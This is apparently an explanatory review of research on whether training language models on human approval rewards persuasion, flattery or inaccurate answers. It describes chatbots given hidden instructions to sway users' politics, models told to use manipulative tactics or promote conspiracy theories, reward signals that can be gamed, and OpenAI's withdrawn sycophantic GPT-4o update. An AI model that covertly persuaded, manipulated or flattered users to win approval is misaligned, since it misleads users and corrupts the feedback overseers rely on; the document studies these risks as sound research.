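This is weak evidence about whether training on human preferences makes models more persuasive, because the pairs recorded persuasion rather than preference. Dalmiere and colleagues built the pairs from an earlier data set, published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people stated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. They paired arguments for the same claim and marked the one that had moved its reader further as the winner, so an argument its reader disliked could beat one that another reader admired.

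The study therefore tested a second way of training on belief change. Testing approval-based training would have required asking people which argument they thought was better, training on those choices, and then measuring both ratings and attitude change.

The result is inconclusive even as a test of persuasion training. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so preference optimization could have added nearly as much as imitation did. Preference optimization also reused the data from the imitation stage, which may have left little to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say their result doesn't show that the two versions are equally persuasive.

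The 2025 study found the reverse: the reward model produced a clear gain and imitation produced none. Its Llama models had already learned to hold general conversations, whereas this model began imitation training right after being trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have benefited more from good examples. How much a method adds depends partly on what the model could already do, and this would apply to approval-based training too.

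### Eight weeks with a chatbot that has an agenda

All of these experiments guaranteed that people would read persuasive text. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

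The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do this once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

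| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (indistinguishable from zero) | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users about basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged them to discuss the economy.

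The rarity of covert arguments only partly explains their smaller effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those additional people, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt condition.

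Velez and colleagues also measured approval. People rated the overt conversation 0.45 standard deviations lower than a control group rated a chat about autumn. The chatbot that changed the most minds was thus less popular, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite when they slowed down their AI.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers calculated the rating. Two of its seven questions lowered the score of a chatbot that seemed biased or seemed to be trying to persuade, and the overt chatbot was plainly trying to persuade. People may also prefer talking about autumn to having a chatbot dispute their politics. Still, the contrast suggests that the sign of the correlation between approval and persuasion depends on how the replies differ. Both may rise when a reply contains more information, but approval may fall as persuasion rises when a reply pushes harder against what the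 person thinks.

Covert persuasion had a smaller downside. People exposed to it trusted the service about as much as other people did and sent about as many messages, but they were slightly more likely to find the service biased and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Which setting is closer to a rating task?

Paid rating resembles the overt conversation in that someone gives the rater a text and pays them to read it. In most other ways it is closer to ordinary use, because any influence on the rater's politics would come from passing remarks. Rating replies in one's own conversations is even closer to the eight-week experiment.

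Neither effect size carries over to approval, because both measure beliefs about the topic. The covert chatbot could exert influence only when someone brought up jobs or money, but a model can mislead people about its own answers in any conversation by making an answer look more thorough or certain than it should. The small covert effect is reassuring about hidden political influence, but it is weak evidence that raters will reject wrong answers, and the large overt effect is equally weak evidence that they will accept them.

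The eight-week study includes a more direct test of what approval-based training would reward. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the covert chatbot to mention basic income in its first reply. They generated a new reply to each message using the overt instructions, then scored both replies with a public reward model trained on preference data. The covert replies averaged 10.3, compared with 7.0 for the overt replies.

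The average combines two different results. In 253 cases, the overt instructions produced a reply that brought up basic income, and the covert reply scored higher in 80% of them. In the other 184, the overt instructions produced a reply that didn't mention basic income, and the covert reply, which did, scored about the same. Training on this reward model would probably discourage a chatbot from lobbying users openly, but these scores give little sign that it would discourage a brief aside.

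After eight weeks, users were less willing to recommend the covert chatbot. A reward model that scores one reply at a time may fail to penalize a fault that people notice only after many conversations, so a developer who optimizes for approval of single replies may lose some approval of the product.

### From belief change to approval

Meta's experiment with hearts showed that developers can optimize for approval. Belief change is probably harder to optimize for. The reward model in the 2025 study learned from one change of opinion per conversation, with no label showing which of several replies had caused it. Approval reward models usually learn from direct comparisons. If the weaker signal was enough to make open models a third more persuasive, developers should expect a good approval signal to raise ratings at least as much.

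None of these four studies trained a model on approval and then checked whether people accepted more wrong answers, so they don't show whether quality would keep up with approval. The closest measure of quality was the accuracy of individual claims.

The 2025 data could still help estimate *r*, the correlation between approval and belief change. Participants rated their conversations, and the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a model whose replies the reward model had selected for persuasiveness. If this selection also raised ratings, *r* is probably positive for those models, and if it lowered them, *r* is probably negative. Comparisons of this kind can't be used to estimate *q*, the correlation between approval and quality, because that requires tasks in which researchers know the right answer and the rater doesn't.

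## Conspiracy-theory conversations: equal belief change, unequal ratings

The evidence that astronauts landed on the Moon is overwhelming, whereas nobody can say what the correct view on basic income is. Experiments on conspiracy theories can therefore test whether people give higher ratings to an AI that argues for the better-supported side. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The experiments measured how much participants' beliefs changed and how they rated the AI.

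### Two equally persuasive AIs

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. Many chose theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy or COVID-19. The researchers kept only people whose confidence in the theory was between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned them to talk with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Each participant could send up to ten messages.

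The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards trained away. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points on average when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The 1.6-point difference could be chance, but the data are also compatible with arguing for the theory having an effect about four points larger. The ratings differed more clearly than the belief changes did.

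| Rating | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 | 0.33 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 | 0.37 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Biased rather than unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) |

People's trust in AI also rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37.

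The second experiment repeated the first with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model was just as willing to promote the theories. This time arguing against the theory had the slightly larger effect, 12.9 points compared with 11.9, which again could be chance. But people still gave the better ratings to the AI that argued for the theory, by 0.28 standard deviations for argument strength and 0.38 for new information. The small difference in persuasion changed direction between the experiments and the difference in ratings did not, so persuasion is unlikely to explain the ratings. (One sentence in the paper, pooling the experiments, has the AI that argued against the theories rated higher. It conflicts with the separate results and with the paper's own discussion, and is probably a slip.)

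The two AIs were equally persuasive on average, but they differed in how often they produced large shifts. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for arguing in favor of it. Arguing for a theory more often produced a modest shift, enough for someone to think there might be something in it. If people gave their highest ratings after large shifts, the AI arguing against the theories should have had an advantage.

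### Higher ratings for less accurate arguments

As in the 2025 political study, an AI model with web search scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, claims by the AI promoting the theories averaged 70, and claims by the AI arguing against them averaged 79. In the second, the averages were 77 and 89. People judged the arguments for the theories to be stronger even though the claims in them were less accurate on average.

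This gap in ratings bears on incentives more directly than the political experiments do. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, a gap of 0.33 standard deviations means that the person who talked to the AI promoting a theory would rate its arguments higher than the other person rated the other AI's about 59% of the time. If people choosing between two responses had the same 59% preference, a reward model trained on their choices would score the conspiracy argument a little under 0.4 points higher. That lead is small but consistent, so an optimizer can exploit it. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody in the experiment saw the two AIs side by side. A rater who could compare them might notice that one had left out most of the evidence.

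The experiments didn't train a model on the ratings, either, so they can't show that a model would start promoting conspiracy theories to get better ratings. A developer who also rewarded accuracy might cancel out the ratings advantage.

The AI that promoted the theories probably got higher ratings because participants rated it before the researchers told them it might have misled them and before a second AI rebutted its false claims. That correction reduced belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than before the experiment. Their opinion of the first AI's arguments may well have fallen too. But a developer who collects a thumbs up right after a reply will also get it before any correction.

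### Telling the model to be truthful

In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average accuracy score rose to about 90 whichever side the model argued. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for them now raised it by only 4.8.

Part of the drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15%. The other 85% must have raised belief by about eight points to produce the overall average, so the instruction weakened the conspiracy arguments without making them harmless.

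A model can mislead people without saying anything false, for example by listing suspicious facts and omitting the ordinary explanation for them. In all three experiments, most of the claims supporting the theories were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting the theories, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points respectively. This is a problem for approval-based training because a rater who looks up every claim in a reply may find nothing wrong and approve it.

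Approval and persuasion also separated most clearly under the truth instruction. The AI arguing against the theories now changed beliefs more than twice as much as the AI promoting them, yet people still rated the promoting AI as slightly more informative and collaborative. The promoting AI's lead on some ratings did shrink, which could mean that persuasiveness contributes to approval. It could equally mean that the more dramatic claims had been entertaining, or that people gave lower ratings in the 15% of conversations that went the other way.

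### Did people just like being agreed with?

A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people prefer an AI that agrees with them. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI arguing against one had to challenge their judgement, while an AI arguing for it could affirm their judgement. Costello and colleagues suggest this as a reason the AIs differed in how collaborative they seemed. This explanation would also fit the eight-week study, where people gave low ratings to a chatbot that openly argued against their views on basic income.

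Agreement is a plausible explanation for the collaboration rating, which had the largest gap, but a poor one for the bias rating. People tend to think that those who agree with them are being fair, yet participants saw the two AIs as about equally biased. Participants also weren't strongly attached to their theories. Their average belief at the start of the first experiment was 55, barely on the believing side of the scale.

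Participants may have rated the conversations supporting the theories higher for new information because those conversations did contain more of it. Someone who has heard the official account many times will learn little from hearing it again, but an obscure detail about a missing document may be new to them, and an invented one certainly will be. In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims supporting the theories scored below 40 for accuracy, about twice the share among claims against them. Invention can't be the whole explanation, however, because a small lead on this rating remained under the truth instruction.

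The participants' starting beliefs offer a better test. Someone who starts at 30 leans against the theory, so they already agree with the AI arguing against it. If agreement drives approval, the ratings lead of the AI promoting the theory should shrink or reverse among these people and grow among those who start at 70. The paper shows how belief change varied with starting belief but doesn't report the same comparison for ratings, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

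If it is correct, it supports the critics' point that winning approval doesn't require persuasion. It doesn't restore confidence in the ratings, since matching a reader's hunch doesn't make an argument stronger. David Rand, one of the researchers, raised a similar concern about commercial chatbots in an interview carried by To Vima. He said their information about conspiracy theories is mostly good, but they also aim to produce responses people like, and it is unclear how far they will correct users instead of flattering them.

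### What the averages leave out

Equal average belief change with unequal average ratings doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds most gave the highest ratings. Suppose two people talk to the AI that promotes a conspiracy theory, and one's belief moves by 4 points and the other's by 24. If one of them rates the AI's arguments 3 and the other rates them 5, the averages are 14 points of belief change and a rating of 4, whether the more persuaded person gave the higher rating or the lower one.

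Costello and colleagues don't report the correlation between ratings and belief change among individuals. They collected both from the same people and have published their processed data, so someone could calculate it. It would be better to do this separately for each AI, because combining the two groups would mix the correlation among individuals with the difference between the AIs.

One finding weakly suggests that the correlation is positive. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a related study in which participants who felt persuaded by an AI arguing against conspiracy theories overwhelmingly credited its rational, evidence-focused approach. But people who have just changed their minds have an obvious reason to call the argument good, and the finding doesn't show what unpersuaded participants thought of the argument.

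Even a strong correlation among individuals would not give us *r*, the correlation across a model's possible replies to the same message. Some people may both rate generously and be easy to persuade. They would create a positive correlation among individuals even if the reply each of them liked best was no more persuasive than the others.

### From beliefs to actions

Clicking thumbs up is an action, and people don't always act on a change of mind. The fourth conspiracy experiment measured both sharing and belief, which were only moderately correlated (0.41 and 0.34). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, measured several kinds of action separately from belief. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

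Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. A third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half.

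Afterwards, participants could take two actions. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second was to use bonus money, by donating part of it to a campaign group, staking it on their investment choice, or giving some up for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know that when they decided.

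The table compares people who talked to the model that used manipulative tactics with people who read the cards. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "View strengthened" covers everyone else, and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | 56% vs 47% | 49% vs 17% | 59% vs 58%* |
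| Changed sides | 49% vs 31% | 65% vs 35% | 55% vs 46% |
| Commitment in principle | 40% vs 34% | 20% vs 17%* | 21% vs 20%* |
| Commitment of money | 15% vs 12%* | 62% vs 52% | 11% vs 10%* |

*Difference small enough to be chance.

Beliefs and actions generally moved in the same direction, but actions moved much less, and the size of the belief effect poorly predicted which actions would change. In finance, the model nearly tripled the share of people whose view strengthened but had no clear effect on how many asked to see an adviser. In public policy, where its effect on beliefs was smaller, more people signed the petition. Some of that increase may have been automatic, because participants saw a petition that matched their final view and the study counted signatures for the model's side. Moving people to that side would raise the count even if nobody became more willing to sign petitions.

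Indian participants were less likely than British or American ones to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to take both kinds of action. Akbulut and colleagues don't report whether the people who changed their beliefs were the ones who acted.

Giving a rating is free, but the finance results give little reason to think this makes ratings follow belief more closely than these actions do. Asking to see an adviser was also free and hardly changed, while staking a bonus was risky and rose by ten percentage points. How closely the action matched the conversation may matter more than its cost, since the model had been arguing about where to invest. A thumbs up matches the conversation even less closely because it rates the AI rather than the fund. Researchers therefore need to measure ratings directly to learn how persuasion affects them.

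In Akbulut and colleagues' health conversations, the model changed more minds when told to use manipulative tactics than when told not to deceive, and people also rated it more helpful (3.16 versus 2.71 on a five-point scale). The manipulative version also led on both measures in the finance conversations, but by less. Unlike the conspiracy experiments, these results suggest a positive link between approval and persuasion, though the instructions changed many things about the conversations at once.

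The policy conversations are more troubling for anyone relying on approval. An AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had asked for them and 8.8% when they hadn't, though the judge was much less reliable on borderline examples than on clear ones. Participants rated the more manipulative version slightly lower for balance (3.50 compared with 3.70), but they rated the two versions almost identically for helpfulness (4.24 and 4.25). Training a reward model only on the helpfulness ratings would therefore have given it almost no signal favoring the less manipulative version.

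## Whether people's ratings of a message predict its effect on them

Health campaigns faced this question long before chatbots existed. A charity with two anti-smoking ads usually can't wait to see which one makes more people quit, so it shows both to a small audience and asks how persuasive they seem. Communication researchers call these ratings *perceived effectiveness*, and they call the change in people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour *actual effectiveness*. Perceived effectiveness, like approval, is a judgement of the message. Persuasion experiments measure actual effectiveness.

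### Picking the better of two messages

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies that had measured both people's ratings of messages and the messages' effects. The message with the higher average rating also had the larger average effect in 58% of 151 pairs, which he couldn't distinguish from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranking by rating and their ranking by effect was −0.05, or effectively zero. The two results differ slightly, perhaps because a study with many messages supplies many pairs but only one correlation.

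This is close to the best-of-12 calculation's *r*, the correlation between approval and belief change across a model's possible replies. If ratings and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a 58% success rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. O'Keefe's results therefore suggest a value between zero and 0.25 for campaign messages. The raters in these studies judged persuasiveness itself, so a thumbs up, which people can give for any reason, would probably predict persuasion less well.

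Some of the mismatch may come from measuring the effects imprecisely. Suppose one ad is more persuasive than another by 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers test each on 200 people. Chance will make the weaker ad look better about 16% of the time, so even ratings that always favored the more persuasive ad would match the test results in only about 84% of such pairs. The true correlation between ratings and effects could therefore be higher than O'Keefe's figures suggest.

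### Correlations among people

Several researchers replied to O'Keefe in defence of ratings, and others cited studies that had found clear positive correlations. The best known of these studies is a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for imprecise measurement. Seth Noar and colleagues later reviewed six studies that followed people who had seen anti-tobacco messages. Ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with quitting.

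These results don't contradict O'Keefe's, because they come from comparing people and his come from comparing messages. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* shows how much the two kinds of comparison can differ, using invented data on 12 readers of three stories. Each reader has one score for how absorbed they were and another for how much the story persuaded them.

| Story | Average absorption | Average persuasion |
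|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 63 |
| B | 67 | 67 |
| C | 63 | 71 |

Among the 12 readers, the correlation between absorption and persuasion is 0.90. But the most absorbing of the three stories is the least persuasive, so anyone who chose a campaign story by absorption would have picked the worst one. O'Keefe's 2018 article treated correlations across readers and correlations across messages as interchangeable, a mistake he later pointed out himself.

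He also suggested why the correlation among people is usually positive. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting is likely both to find an anti-smoking ad convincing and to quit. A smoker with no such plans may dismiss the ad and carry on smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the ad had no effect on either smoker.

*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* argues instead that finding a message effective leads to persuasion, rather than the reverse, because that account fitted the data better in two surveys of about 200 people each. If that is right, making a message seem more convincing should also make it more persuasive, but O'Keefe's comparisons of messages give little sign of this.

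A three-week trial with 1,514 American teenagers gave mixed evidence on whether ratings predict effects. Teenagers who watched anti-vaping ads rated them as more discouraging than others rated neutral videos about vaping (3.89 compared with 2.91 out of 5), and they ended up less open to vaping. But when the trial compared ads about health with ads about addiction, the health ads got higher ratings (3.99 compared with 3.80), while the difference in openness to vaping was small enough that it could be due to chance. Anti-vaping ads are easy to tell apart from neutral videos. An optimizer choosing among 12 replies to the same message has a harder task, more like choosing between the two sets of ads.

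Asking people about their own views works better than asking them to rate a message. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This supports using people's stated views, the main measure in persuasion experiments, to find out which message works better. The effects can still differ in size. In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, actions changed much less than beliefs.

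### OpenAI's ChangeMyView scores

Some published persuasion scores for AI models are themselves ratings. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to whoever persuaded them. OpenAI used the forum to test its models, and its *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on the o1 model, describes the method.

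OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive human replies, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these evaluations to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between about 80 and 90.

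The scores had risen quickly from the 38th percentile for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. Despite that headline, OpenAI compared individual replies, using evaluators' grades of how persuasive they were. The people who had written the posts never saw the AI replies, so they couldn't award them a delta, the mark for a reply that changes someone's view. The score also doesn't show whether the evaluators changed their own minds.

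The percentile also depends on how OpenAI counted ties, which the system card doesn't explain. If the human and AI grades were both spread evenly over the five points, a fifth of comparisons would be ties, and the AI reply would have the higher grade only 40% of the time. So if OpenAI didn't adjust for ties, GPT-3.5's score of 38 might mean that its replies were graded about as highly as the human ones.

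OpenAI ran three other persuasion tests on o1. In one, people saw two political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive. In another, one AI model tried to manipulate a second into making a payment, and in the last, into saying a particular word. OpenAI described the risk as convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, but none of the four tests measured a person's belief before and after reading something. It rated o1 a "Medium" persuasion risk. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists the same four tests for a later model and describes the ChangeMyView test as an attempt to "directly measure persuasiveness".

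These scores may still be useful evidence about approval. In the test with pairs of political messages, the latest GPT-4o did better than all the o1 models, although o1 without its safety measures came close, winning 47.1% of comparisons. OpenAI says this GPT-4o took more user preference data into account. If the extra data helped, training on people's choices made the model better at producing messages that people choose, as approval-based training should. But GPT-4o and o1 differed in many other ways, and the result doesn't show which would change more minds.

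### An 83% preference for AI arguments

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used the same forum to compare AI arguments with human comments that had earned a delta. They used posts and comments on social and political subjects, all from before 2016 so that none of the comments could be AI-written. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models reply to the posts, with the line "You have one chance to change my view" added. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the AI argument more likely than the human one to change the poster's view.

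The human comments had changed the poster's mind, but no poster had read the AI ones, so the crowdworkers were predicting how someone else would react. They may have been right that the AI arguments would have worked better. They may also have underrated some of the human comments, because a commenter could earn a delta over several exchanges, and one comment from a longer conversation can look weak on its own.

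The AI arguments also had a different tone. Dönmez and Falenska used automatic classifiers to detect nine kinds of social appeal, such as sharing knowledge or expressing trust. Nearly all the AI arguments expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Trust was the second-rarest appeal in the human comments that earned deltas. The crowdworkers found the AI arguments more agreeable, so they may have been rewarding a polite tone that successful human persuaders seldom used.

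That doesn't prove the tone is ineffective, since few people may have tried it. Earlier research on the forum found that comments were more likely to earn a delta if they matched the kind of appeal in the post. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments did this even more than the successful human ones, which might have helped them persuade the posters.

The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI's evaluators put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile, but these crowdworkers strongly preferred arguments from GPT-3.5 Turbo and models of similar ability. Both tests used human comments chosen for their persuasiveness. OpenAI's evaluators graded one reply at a time using a rubric, while the crowdworkers compared two, and the prompts and posts also differed. If such choices can move a model from losing to humans to beating them easily, neither score is a good estimate of how many people's minds the model would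 change.

The political experiments, by contrast, measured persuasion by asking people their own opinions before and after a conversation, so nobody had to predict another person's reaction or judge an argument's quality.

### Swapped choices

People's ratings may also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

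Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses, as they would in approval-based training. After each choice, a page showed them the response they had picked, and they explained why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the other response instead. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One pair of responses answered a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

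The 91% figure doesn't measure how often training data is wrong, because participants made their original choices with both responses in front of them, and a developer would have recorded those choices correctly. After the swap they saw only one response, so some may have forgotten what the other said. Others may have noticed the change without mentioning it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps when asked at the end. The result still suggests that many of the preferences were weak, and that asking raters for their reasons is a poor way to check their choices.

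How often people agree is a better guide to the amount of noise. The participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time. If one response in each pair really was better, and everyone was equally likely to pick it, each person would have been right about 67% of the time. If their mistakes were also independent, a majority of 25 such raters would be right about 97% of the time.

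AI judges have a similar problem. Wu asked 15 models to choose between responses and then told them, wrongly, that they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu described their choice correctly and pressured them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. The pressure came from the person asking the questions. A developer would have more reason to worry if text within a response could have the same effect on a judge.

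### Noise and regular error

Unstable ratings don't necessarily help a model exploit approval, since random errors mostly cancel out in a large data set. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels randomly reversed. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average margin by which a small model scored preferred responses above rejected ones. For a larger model, halving the margin required reversing 33% of the labels.

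Wu then used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. Reversing half the labels left no information about people's preferences in the data. The replies chosen by the small model trained on those labels scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. The small model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

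Noisy labels can still do some harm. As the labels became less informative, the correlation between the reward model's scores and reply length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. An optimizer could then raise its score by writing longer replies, even if raters didn't prefer them. This would exploit the reward model but not people's approval, because their ratings wouldn't rise.

A regular error, by contrast, does not average out over many ratings. Suppose an honest answer deserves an average rating of 6.0 and a worse answer deserves 5.6, but a friendly opening adds 0.4 to the worse answer's rating and a confident tone adds 0.2, bringing its average to 6.2. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2, one rating of each answer will put the worse one ahead about 53% of the time, which looks like noise. With 1,000 ratings of each, the worse answer will have the higher average about 99% of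 the time.

The model must also be able to control whatever causes the error, such as how a reply begins or how technical it is. If raters tend to prefer the response on the left, that error is regular, but a model can't choose where its response appears, and developers can randomize the order.

The ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed contain both kinds of instability. They closely examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges, including the greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. They concluded that in 57% of these cases the person probably had no real preference. Another 32% involved content that people could reasonably judge in different ways. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

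Wording also affected ratings in a second data set, where people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100, but gave a differently worded version of essentially the same request a 0. When two requests had equivalent meanings, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. This would be exploitable if the same wording made most people more lenient, but the differences would largely cancel out if each wording made some people more lenient and others stricter. A large gap in one person's ratings could occur in either case.

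Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They conclude that inconsistency is not just noise. But part of the difference in scores could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The difference also doesn't show which group judged harm more accurately.

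Sceptics therefore have reason to expect noise to slow all learning, including learning to exploit approval. But noise can't explain the 83% preference for AI arguments, because random choices would have split about evenly. Under the standard formula for reward models, an 83% preference means the AI arguments score about 1.6 points higher, a large enough difference for an optimizer to pursue. People may have preferred the AI arguments because they were better. Researchers could investigate this by adding "I understand your perspective" to randomly chosen arguments. The phrase adds no evidence, so if it made people rate the reasoning as stronger, a model could exploit that, whether or not the phrase changed anyone's mind.

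## Approval won by agreement: the withdrawn GPT-4o update and later experiments

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It is the clearest case so far of a widely used model whose approval did not match its quality. Researchers already had a likely explanation. According to a review of later research, *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that replies matching a user's stated view often get higher preference ratings, and that optimizing for those ratings can make a model less truthful.

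### What OpenAI changed

The update combined several changes meant to help GPT-4o make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account of the episode, from 2 May 2025, OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't explain in the account what the main signal measured.

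Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The calculation assumes that each reply's training score is a weighted average of two scores, one from the main signal and one from users' clicks.

| | Main signal | Clicks | Average with 35% weight on clicks | Average with 50% weight on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
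| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once clicks have more than 40% of the weight. If clicks start at 20% and two changes each add 15 points, either change alone raises their weight to only 35%, and the candid reply still scores higher. Both changes together raise it to 50%, and the flattering reply scores higher, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would not see the problem.

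### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the company checks something like hundreds of signals, and noted that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky.

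The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. In such tests OpenAI looks at, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to exploit approval would have done well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

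People's approval of single replies had therefore poorly predicted their approval of the product after a weekend of use. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with faults that people come to dislike, as some did with the flattery, but less with faults they never discover, such as a confident wrong answer about a tax return. OpenAI also said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and would hold back a model over behavioural problems even if its A/B results were good.

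### How far the account isolates the cause

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says the changes "may have" tipped the model toward agreement, and that feedback clicks "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Restoring the earlier version removed every change at once, so the improvement that followed can't be traced to a particular change.

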